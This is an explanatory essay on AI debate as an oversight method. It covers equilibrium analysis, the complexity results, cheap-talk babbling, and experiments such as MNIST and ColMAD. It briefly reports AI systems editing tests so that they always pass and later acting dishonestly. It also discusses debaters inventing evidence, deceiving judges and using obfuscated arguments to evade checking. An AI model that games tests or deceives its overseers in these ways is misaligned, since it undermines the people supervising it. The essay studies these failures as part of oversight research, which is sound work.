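# Does AI debate end in the truth? Equilibrium and outcome predictions for debate as an oversight protocol

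## What is the debate game, and what counts as a truthful outcome?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge names a winner, and training rewards the debater that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate works as oversight only if the winning strategy is to tell the truth. This condition is a claim about the game's equilibrium, which is what happens when each debater plays as well as it can against the other.

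Developers train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, so they need a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. A program can check a sum with a known answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a harder case in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, and some of the requirements aren't in the instructions. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly. Poor supervision also causes problems beyond the task at hand. Li and colleagues note that in slightly misconfigured software-engineering environments, AI systems often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of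 these systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering what a human supervisor can do as tasks get harder. A person can label a photograph, so an AI system can learn to do it by imitation. Most people couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but they can recognise a good one and reward it. On still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.

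### The 2018 protocol

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins. The instruction to the judge might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
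5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. One debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Feeling certain is no reason for the judge to stop the debate, since a judge who stopped after the passport objection would have gone to Alaska for a bad reason.

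The debaters in this exchange follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater that abandons its answer halfway ("no, wait, Hawaii") loses. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games. One game between two strong players is still evidence about that move, and a novice can judge who won by counting the score.

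The protocol does not assign sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood, unlike a lawyer or a contestant in a school debate. The debate is part of training, and afterwards a user can ask the question and stop after step 2, taking the answer without any argument.

The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The original paper treats this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The paper expresses the hope that, if the claim holds, three other things will also be true. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that some form of self-play, in which copies of a model train against each other, comes close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting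 debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained with no safety measures. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), said that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) criticises the original paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This is a little harsh, as the paper proves a theorem about optimal play, but it doesn't prove the prediction about Nash equilibria.

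### Solving a small debate

A toy example with invented numbers introduces the tools that later work uses. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, must answer whether a long rental contract lets the tenant leave early. Both know that it does, but the judge has no time to read the contract. Alice answers first. Bob hears her answer, then either agrees or argues for the opposite answer. If they agree, the judge tosses a coin to pick the winner. If they disagree, the judge sides with the true answer 80% of the time.

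| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (true) | Agrees | 50% | 50% |
| Yes (true) | Disputes | 80% | 20% |
| No (false) | Agrees | 50% | 50% |
| No (false) | Disputes | 20% | 80% |

The two chances always add up to 100%, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting 50 from every entry would make it zero-sum without changing any of the best moves.

Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and stepping back to the move before (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). Bob moves last. If Alice says "yes", Bob has a 50% chance of winning by agreeing and 20% by disputing, so he agrees. If she says "no", he has a 50% chance by agreeing and 80% by disputing, so he disputes. Alice can foresee both replies, so she knows she has a 50% chance of winning with "yes" and 20% with "no". She therefore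 says "yes", Bob agrees, and both have told the truth.

This solution is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that play is optimal after every possible earlier move, including moves that nobody makes. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose Bob's plan is to agree with whatever Alice says. Alice cannot gain by switching from "yes" to "no", since both answers give her 50%, and Bob cannot gain by changing his plan while Alice says "yes". This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame perfect, because Bob's plan would be a mistake if Alice lied. Both equilibria produce the same truthful exchange, but the difference matters in training. Irving and colleagues worry that both debaters could become honest and forget how to refute lies, and that one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while.

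Both equilibria give Alice the same 50% chance of winning because all Nash equilibria of a finite two-player zero-sum game have the same payoffs. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) set out in modern terms in *Multiagent Systems*. The first player's equilibrium payoff is called the value of the game, and it equals the most that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium payoffs can differ in other games. In the stag hunt, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters can hunt a deer together or catch hares separately. Both outcomes are equilibria, and although one is better for both hunters, the equilibrium concept alone doesn't determine which will occur. For debate, the theory predicts how often each debater wins once the judge's behaviour is fixed, with the judge treated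 as part of the rules rather than as a third player.

However, the value doesn't show whether the answers are true. Suppose the judge instead has always heard that tenants cannot leave early, and sides with the true answer only 40% of the time. Alice would now win 40% of the time if she said "yes", because Bob would dispute it, and 50% if she said "no", because Bob would agree. So she says "no", and both debaters give the false answer. The value is still 50%, so the win rate is the same as with the first judge.

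The same calculation works for any judge. In this small game, both debaters give the true answer if the judge favours the truth on that question more than half the time, and the false answer if the judge favours it less than half the time. A judge who favours the truth 80% of the time therefore gets a true answer every time, while one who favours the falsehood 60% of the time gets a false answer every time, so equilibrium play does not average out the judge's errors.

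With the original judge, truth is also a dominant strategy, a stronger property which means that it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. Alice never does worse by saying "yes", and Bob never does worse by always giving the true answer. Shoham and Leyton-Brown remark that dominant strategies are rare in naturally occurring games but important in games that experts design. Some researchers aim for dominance because debate protocols are designed games.

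With a small change to the rules, telling the truth is no longer a dominant strategy for Alice. Suppose that she can support a "no" only by misquoting clause 4 or clause 9, and that Bob can quote only one clause in reply and must pick it before seeing her argument. If Bob picks the misquoted clause, Alice wins 10% of the time; if he picks the other one, she wins 70%. Against a Bob who always quotes clause 4, Alice does best to misquote clause 9. But she still tells the truth in a Stackelberg equilibrium with her as the leader, meaning that she commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, learns it and responds as well as possible. Alice then wins 10% of the time if she commits to one particular misquotation, 40% if she commits to choosing the clause by coin toss, and 50% if she commits to the truth.

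In a finite zero-sum game, a leader who can randomise gets exactly the value of the game, so the Stackelberg concept changes how much the follower has to know but not the predicted win rate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove such a guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They show that for each of Alice's strategies, Bob has a strategy that can hold it in check, but they construct Bob's strategy from that particular strategy of Alice's. Li and colleagues regard this as much weaker than dominance and expect training towards dominant strategies to be more stable in practice.

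### Three meanings of a truthful debate

A debate that ends well is usually called truth-promoting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) takes the winning debater's answer as the outcome of the debate and measures how far it is from the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if that distance is zero in every Nash equilibrium and every possible state of the world, and ε-truth-promoting if it never exceeds ε. A weaker version bounds only the average distance. Because the definition covers every equilibrium, one truthful equilibrium is not enough. For example, if the judge in the contract debate sided with the truth exactly half the time, both truthful and false answers would be equilibria, and the debate would not be truth-promoting.

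Discussions of debate often treat as one three outcomes that don't always occur together: the judge picks the correct side, the debater gives the true answer, and every statement in the debate is honest.

Experiments usually measure whether the judge is right. Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, using an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, and when these were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the judge favoured the honest debater on 88.9% of images. Half of the debaters' answers were false regardless of the judge's accuracy, because the experimenters had told one debater to lie. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of what debaters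 would say if they could choose their answers. A debater trained to play optimally would choose the honest answer on images where honesty beats every lie, but would lie on many of the others. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which the judge was especially prone to accept.

Requiring every statement to be honest is stricter than requiring a true answer. Alice could correctly say that the tenant may leave early but support it with an invented quotation. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. A judge who follows this instruction may declare Bob the winner even though his answer is false, giving up the first outcome to protect the third.

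Training should produce a debater that gives true answers, because users receive the debater's answer and never see the judge. A correct verdict matters because it rewards those answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater answers almost all questions correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, likewise define honesty as giving correct answers. They concede that this definition is incomplete for long outputs. A research paper can contain only true claims and still mislead through its framing, and a debate about whether the paper contains untrue claims might not catch that.

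Whether debate produces true answers depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. The first, existence, is whether the rules and the judge produce a game whose equilibria are truthful. Irving and colleagues proved that they do for all problems in the complexity class PSPACE, given an idealised judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. The second, feasibility, is whether honesty is still the better strategy when debaters have limited computing power. If Alice misquotes one clause in a contract of a thousand and Bob can check only one, he will almost never find the misquote, so lying becomes her better strategy.

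Learnability is whether training arrives at the truthful equilibrium, given that limited debaters could play it. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and they describe the lack of a robust way to show that a model has explored its best strategies as a major gap in their argument. The contract debate shows why training could fail to reach that equilibrium. If the judge sides with the truth 80% of the time, lying lowers Alice's chance of winning by 30 percentage points when Bob disputes the lie. With a judge at 51%, the equilibrium is just as truthful, but lying lowers her chance by only one point, so training gets a very weak signal in favor of honesty.

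## Does competition alone make the truth win?

Irving and colleagues proved that truthful optimal play exists for a very large class of problems. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) proved that rewarding two debaters for winning guarantees no improvement over a judge who never hears the debate. Both results concern zero-sum games between debaters of unlimited ability, but they are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the judge can check.

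### One disputed claim can settle a huge question

The positive result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible", and Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time procedure.

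NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. One example is whether a large Sudoku puzzle has a solution, since a solution may be very hard to find but is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory each time. Theorists expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

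A single AI system can convince the judge of any "yes" in NP by presenting the proof. A small logic formula shows what an opponent adds. In the formula below, x, y and z can each be true or false, ∃ means "there is a value of" and ∀ means "for every value of":

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The formula is true if there is some x such that, for every y, some z makes all three brackets true. In the debate, Alice argues that the formula is true and Bob argues that it is false. Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, then Alice picks z. The judge substitutes the three values and checks the brackets.

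Alice can win by opening with x = true, which satisfies the first bracket. The other two brackets require exactly one of y and z to be true, so whatever Bob picks for y, Alice picks the opposite for z. If she opens with x = false, Bob can pick y = false, and the first bracket fails. Alice therefore wins with best play, so the formula is true. But only three of the eight possible endings favour her, so a judge who looked at endings at random would usually see her lose. As in Go, a single ending is good evidence only when both players have chosen their moves well.

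If we swap the last two quantifiers, Alice must name z before Bob names y. He then copies her value and wins. The new formula is false, so the debate again gives the right answer.

A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, but the judge still checks only one. Irving and colleagues generalise this by proving that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many turns, gives the correct answer. The proof is short because it relies mainly on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem translates into a formula game of manageable size. In this game, Alice can force a win when the answer is yes, and Bob can when it is no. Li and colleagues trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating Turing machines, a theoretical model of computers.

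Irving and colleagues give a more natural example, which is to count the primes in a large range. Take the range from 0 to 15, which contains six primes, and suppose that Alice claims there are seven. She must also give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. Since the total is false, at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which:

1. Alice says that 0–7 contains four primes and 8–15 contains three. Bob disputes 8–15, which contains only two.
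2. Alice says that 8–11 contains one and 12–15 contains two. Bob disputes 12–15.
3. Alice says that 12–13 contains one and 14–15 contains one. Bob disputes 14–15.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had claimed six at the start and counted honestly from then on, Bob would have had no false number to point to. Doubling the range adds one step, so a debate over all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 steps.

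The judge's workload can be even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge must read. In its cross-examination protocol, Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s to learn which gate Bob means, one for the gate's output and two for its inputs. A circuit with a million gates requires about 23 bits. The paper also proves that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way while reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

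Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that Bob can always find the false half. A debater with limited computing power may fail to do this against an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that would take too much computation to find.

### When the judge can check nothing

The prime-counting debate works because the judge can test 15 directly. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if they can never reveal it, since each can say "heads" as easily as "tails".

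Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. Messages are free to send, don't bind the sender, and can't be verified. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in 1982, with one informed adviser and one listener who must act. The model always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages have no connection to the facts and the listener ignores them. The listener can't learn anything from such messages, and the adviser has nothing to gain by making them informative if the listener will ignore them anyway.

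*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which benchmarks honesty in language models, notes that babbling is usually only one of several equilibria. Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too high. A precise report would not be credible, but the adviser can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The adviser therefore prefers the lower estimate when the truth is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, and has no reason to lie. The listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031. The adviser can be partly honest because both sides want the estimate to be roughly right, an interest that a debater who only wants to win does not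 share with the judge.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to two language models debating a yes-or-no question. Debater A must argue for yes and debater B for no. The judge starts with the initial answers and explanations of the two models, written X₀, and then updates on their messages:

Λ = Λ₀(X₀) + ℓ_A + ℓ_B

Here Λ₀ is the logarithm of the judge's odds on "yes" before the debate. ℓ_A is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of A's message if the answer is yes and its probability if the answer is no. ℓ_B is the same quantity for B's message.

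Suppose a judge starts out 60% confident that a report contains an error, which is odds of 3 to 2. If A's message is twice as likely when there is an error as when there isn't, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. If A would send the same message either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the judge stays at 60%.

In Chen and colleagues' main negative result, Proposition 2.4, the judge first commits to a rule that turns transcripts into verdicts. Each rule is evaluated at the debaters' equilibrium that makes the judge wrong most often. The lowest worst-case error rate the judge can achieve by choosing among rules is exactly R₀, the error rate of a judge who uses only X₀.

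The worst case is at most R₀ because the judge can always ignore the debate. It is also at least R₀, because under every rule the debaters have a babbling equilibrium, in which the transcript carries no information about the answer beyond X₀. Babbling need not sound like noise. For example, if the judge's rule favours a confident tone, both debaters will sound confident whatever the truth is.

### Why checking removes the babbling equilibrium

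Chen and colleagues briefly justify the babbling step on the grounds that a debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, which depends only on X₀ and the messages. The argument also requires the same messages to be available whether the answer is yes or no. The debaters then face the same zero-sum game either way, so they can play the same strategies. If they do, the judge learns nothing about the answer from the transcript.

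If both debaters know the answer, the result is stronger than the proposition. The game is the same whether the answer is yes or no, and all its equilibria have the same value. A therefore wins exactly as often when the answer is yes as when it is no, in every equilibrium and not just the one that is worst for the judge.

There is an exception when the debaters know different things. Suppose A and B each see a different coin toss, and the correct answer is yes if the two coins differ. The judge asks both for their results and rules for A if the reports differ. If both report honestly, the verdict is always right. Neither can gain by lying, because each has a 50% chance of winning whatever they report. But they have no reason to be honest either, so they could just as well report at random.

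Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both found settings in which competitive debate helped judges. Chen and colleagues suggest that the debaters there reached an informative equilibrium, but their own model has no equilibrium that helps the judge when the debaters are equally informed and there is nothing to check. More likely, the messages were not pure cheap talk. For example, Kenton and colleagues used a system that marked which of the debaters' quotations exactly matched the source text.

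Now suppose debater A can point to a passage in the report, and the judge can verify whether it contains an error. A wins if it does, and B wins otherwise. When the report contains an error, A can win every time by pointing to it, so babbling is no longer an equilibrium. When the report is sound, A has no error to point to, and B wins. All equilibria still share one value, which made pure cheap talk hopeless, but that value to A is now 100% when the report contains an error and 0% when it is sound. Every equilibrium therefore leads to the correct verdict.

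The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the judge always recognises a real error but catches an invented one only with probability c. When the report is sound, A will invent an error and win with probability 1 − c. If half of all reports contain errors, the judge's error rate is (1 − c)/2. A judge who catches 70% of invented errors is therefore wrong 15% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. Competition improves on guessing whenever c is above zero.

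The theorem and the proposition therefore differ in whether the evidence available to a debater depends on the truth. Alice has a winning line of play in the formula game only if the formula is true, whereas a debater in the cheap-talk game can say the same things with the same effect whether they are true or false.

The two judges also have different weaknesses. The judge in the theorem has all the relevant information, namely the formula, but lacks the computing power to solve it, while the judge in the proposition reasons perfectly but lacks information. If that perfect reasoner had the formula, it would solve it without needing a debate.

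Economists have studied intermediate cases, in which speakers can prove some of what they say. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a classic condition for such games, which is that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one speaker wants it known. Debates with assigned opposing sides meet this condition because one debater always defends the correct answer. In the original analysis, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) warn that competition is not generally enough when the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated listener who knows the speakers' interests and which facts matter may not need competition at all. For example, a buyer can assume that a seller who withholds an inspection report has a bad one.

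Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that the listener needs surprisingly little proof when they know only that the speakers want different outcomes. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, studied two opposed speakers who can lie, but bigger lies reduce their payoffs more. Under a mild restriction on the listener's beliefs, the game has essentially one equilibrium, in which the listener learns only part of the truth. A debate in which the judge sometimes catches and punishes lies probably resembles this case more than either of the two extremes.

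### Competition and collaboration in error detection

Chen and colleagues tested competitive debate on RealMistake, a benchmark in which a model must decide whether another model's response contains a mistake. The main results use GPT-4's responses to three tasks: writing maths problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Two models argued for opposite verdicts, and the model that played the first debater was also the judge. The experimenters prompted the models but did not train them to win, so the results do not show what debaters would do in equilibrium.

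The main measure was the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of mistakes that the method flags) and gives more weight to recall. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 over ten runs. Its score fell to 62.1 when it judged a competitive debate between itself and Llama 3.1 70B, and to 42.9 when its opponent was the weaker Mistral Small.

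Proposition 2.4 doesn't explain this drop, because its judge can always ignore the debate and so never does worse than it would without one. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to how easily real judges are misled. Their transcripts include debaters who misread the task's requirements, invented evidence and made overconfident claims. The judge could have checked many of these claims, because its prompt contained the whole task and the whole response. The experiment is therefore evidence that judges can fail to use information they have, which is a different problem from lacking it.

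Their alternative, ColMAD, is a collaborative protocol. Each debater still defends one of the two verdicts, but the instructions describe the debate as a joint search for the truth. The models debate only if their initial answers differ. Each debater names two to four tests that would settle the question and applies them to both sides. It quotes the relevant requirements, and a program marks which quotations match the text exactly. Each debater must also accept or respond to the opponent's strongest correct point, admit one way its own argument could be wrong, and state its confidence.

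Across four pairings of models with ten runs each, ColMAD scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate. ColMAD skips cases on which the models agree, but that explains only part of the difference, since competitive debate with the same shortcut still scored lower for every pair. ColMAD improved much less on a single model. GPT-4o-mini and Llama together scored 2.1 or 2.6 points above the better of the two alone, depending on which one judged. GPT-4o-mini paired with Mistral Small scored 79.4, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's 81.0 alone. ColMAD also gave no improvement when both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, which limits what the result implies for self-play. In a single run, they scored 80.9, against 82.2 for one copy alone.

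The F2 scores also exaggerate how much better collaboration is. About 62% of the responses contain a mistake, so a program that flagged every response would score about 89, higher than the ColMAD average for any pair. The published F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, let us work out how many responses each method flagged. The table shows the results for two of the tasks in a single run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Llama as the second debater.

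| Task | Method | Mistakes found (of 87) | Sound responses wrongly flagged (of 53) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 67% |
| Maths problems | Competitive debate | 56 | 28 | 58% |
| Maths problems | ColMAD | 87 | 48 | 66% |
| Answerability | GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 | 59% |
| Answerability | Competitive debate | 32 | 12 | 52% |
| Answerability | ColMAD | 78 | 42 | 64% |
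| Either task | Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 62% |

Competitive debate still does worst, but ColMAD leads it by only 8 percentage points in correct verdicts on the maths task and 11 on answerability, compared with 25 and 43 points in F2. Much of the F2 difference arises because competitive debate made the judge accept more responses, both sound and flawed. Under ColMAD, the judge found every mistake on the maths task by flagging 135 of the 140 responses.

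Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for collaboration. They prove that when each debater's payoff equals the information its message adds about the correct answer, the judge does at least as well as under competition. The comparison itself favours collaboration, because it uses the best equilibrium of the collaborative game and the worst equilibrium of the competitive one.

The collaborative payoff is also hard to train with in practice. A trainer can't measure how much a message reveals about the correct answer without knowing that answer, and debate is meant for questions where the trainer doesn't know it. Training for competitive debate needs only the judge's verdict. ColMAD avoids the problem by prompting the models to cooperate, which works as long as they follow the prompt. Chen and colleagues leave training with the collaborative payoff to future work.

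### Designing a rule for picking the winner

Another option is to keep the competition and improve the judge's rule. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debates in which the truth limits the arguments each side can make. The judge doesn't know which of the possible situations is real, but knows how likely each is and which arguments each side would have in it. The judge publicly commits to a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then choose their arguments simultaneously. When they know each other's options, each situation is a zero-sum game, and the judge can calculate from its value how often the wrong side will win.

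In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. The politician doesn't know which side has the 32 and has time to check only eight cases. Two economists, one on each side, must each submit four cases that support their view. Both can easily do this, so checking the eight cases doesn't help the politician work out which side has the 32.

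However, the economist with 32 cases has far more to choose from. If the politician announced a preference for countries with seven-letter names, that economist would be more likely to have four that fit, even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a general method. The side with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets of four, while the side with 8 can form 70. Before the debate, the politician randomly highlights about 0.45% of all possible sets for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted, and a coin toss made in advance decides each pairing of two highlighted sets. The stronger side will have about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the weaker side will usually have none. If the weaker side has one, the stronger side almost certainly has one that beats it. A rule of this kind picks the right economist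 more than 99.99% of the time.

That rule requires the economists to know each other's cases, because the stronger side must choose a set that beats any set the weaker side might submit. If they don't know them, the politician can instead rank all the sets at random and let the highest-ranked submission win. The weaker side has 70 of the 36,030 available sets, so it wins about 0.2% of the time. If each economist submitted one case instead of a set of four, the weaker side would have 8 of the 40 available cases and would win 20% of the time.

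Pure cheap talk is the special case of this model in which both sides have the same arguments available in every situation. If each side is also equally likely to be right, every rule picks the wrong side half the time.

Good rules can be hard to find. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete. The best rule may also leave some verdicts to chance. In one of their examples, a rule that does so is wrong 5% of the time, while every rule that always names a definite winner is wrong at least 5.6% of the time. In the minimum-wage example, the debaters would in principle have to work out their best choices from a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

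The method also works only if the side that should win has more arguments. A false view may have many true but unrepresentative examples in its favour, and a rule that rewards the side with more arguments would then pick the wrong side almost every time. The judge must know enough about the subject to expect the evidence to favour the truth.

Debates with several turns are also harder to judge because the judge sees only the replies the debaters actually give. Suppose Alice goes left or right, and then Bob chooses left or right. The judge may want to reward Bob for planning to copy Alice, but not for planning to go left whatever she does. If Alice goes left, Bob goes left under both plans, so the judge cannot tell which plan he had. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how well a judge can do from the actual replies alone.

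## Does it matter who answers first and how many AIs take part?

In the contract debate, Bob heard Alice's answer before giving his own. The prediction would have been the same if they had answered at the same time, because with a judge who usually sides with the truth, the true answer is the better choice for each of them whatever the other says.

The order can matter when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose one of three drugs caused a patient's rash, and the judge favors drug 1 over drug 2 as the cause, drug 2 over drug 3, and drug 3 over drug 1. If Alice answers first, Bob can always name a drug that the judge favors over hers. She loses whatever she says, so she has no reason to name the right drug. If they answer simultaneously, the only equilibrium is for each to pick a drug at random, which gives them even chances of winning but doesn't make their answers more reliable.

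Irving and colleagues expected speaking order might favour one side and suggested three remedies. The debaters could make their statements at the same time, though the game might then be noisier or harder to learn. They could hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles what the judge has to read. Or the judge could give the disadvantaged side a bonus, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. A bonus requires the judge to score the debaters instead of just naming a winner.

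### Declaring an answer in advance

In a 2018 experiment on MNIST digits, Irving and colleagues measured the effects of moving first and of committing to an answer. Debaters took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. A search program played the debaters, instead of trained models. It had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations of the game before choosing each pixel, so its play was close to the best possible.

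In one version, both debaters declared a digit at the start, and the judge compared only those two digits. In the other, the liar declared nothing and the judge picked the most likely of all ten digits. The liar won if that digit was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Who moves first | Honest debater wins, no declaration | Honest debater wins, both declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
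| 4 | 48.2% | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The second mover has the advantage in every condition. A debater with a winning plan for moving first can also use it when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel each turn. The honest debater gains 14 to 17 percentage points from moving second without a declaration, but only about 3 with one.

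Declarations help the honest debater because a liar who hasn't committed can start with pixels that would suit several wrong digits and settle on one later. The honest debater then has to rule out all nine wrong digits. Once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater has to rule out only that one. Declarations help even though the experiment let the liar choose the best lie for each image. The program played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits, and the liar counted as the winner if it won any of them.

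The best-known result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, therefore combines two effects. Letting the debaters choose the pixels raised accuracy to 74.4% on average, and the declarations added the remaining 14.5 points. With four pixels, most of the gain came from the declarations. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59.7% without them and to 85.2% with them. When the honest debater had to move first without a declaration, the debate hardly helped.

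### A listener with time for two arguments

A judge who knows why a debater chose a piece of evidence can learn more from it than the MNIST judge, which ignores why each pixel was chosen. How much more depends on the order in which the debaters speak. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this with a small model. Each of five facts favours debater 1 or debater 2, and the debater favoured by at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts. The judge knows none of them and has time to hear only two. Debaters cannot lie, and they can mention only facts in their own favour.

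There are 32 possible combinations of facts. A debate is measured by the number of combinations in which the judge decides wrongly, with a coin toss counting as half a mistake.

When only one debater speaks, the judge asks debater 1 for two facts. If the judge accepts any two, debater 1 wins wrongly whenever it has exactly two, which is 10 combinations. A better rule is to accept only two facts from {1, 2, 3} or both facts from {4, 5}. A debater with three facts always has two in the same group, so it never loses wrongly. A debater with only two facts wins wrongly if both are in the same group, so the rule errs in 4 combinations, the fewest possible with one speaker.

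**Simultaneous arguments.** Each debater names one fact without knowing what the other will name. The best rule makes 5 mistakes. One such rule arranges the facts in a circle and lets debater 2 win if its fact is next to debater 1's. In ten combinations, neither debater has a fact that is sure to win, so each has to guess what the other will name, and the right side wins only half the time.

**Arguments in turn.** Debater 1 names a fact, and debater 2 replies with another. The best rule makes only 3 mistakes:

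| Debater 1 names | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose debater 1 names fact 2. If debater 2 replies with neither fact 3 nor fact 5, the judge can infer that both of those facts favour debater 1, even though nobody mentioned them. With fact 2, that makes three facts in debater 1's favour, so debater 1 deserves to win. When the debaters speak simultaneously, debater 2 cannot choose its fact in response to debater 1's, so the judge can infer less from the facts it leaves out.

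The rule still fails in three cases. If debater 1 has only facts 1 and 2, it names fact 1, debater 2 cannot reply with fact 2, and debater 1 wins with a minority of the facts. The same happens if debater 1 has only facts 3 and 4. If debater 1 has facts 1, 3 and 5, debater 2 can answer each one, and debater 1 loses despite having a majority of the facts.

Under this rule, if debater 1 names fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3, debater 1 wins, and debater 1 still wins if they swap facts. The two facts are equally informative, but neither is a good reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this.

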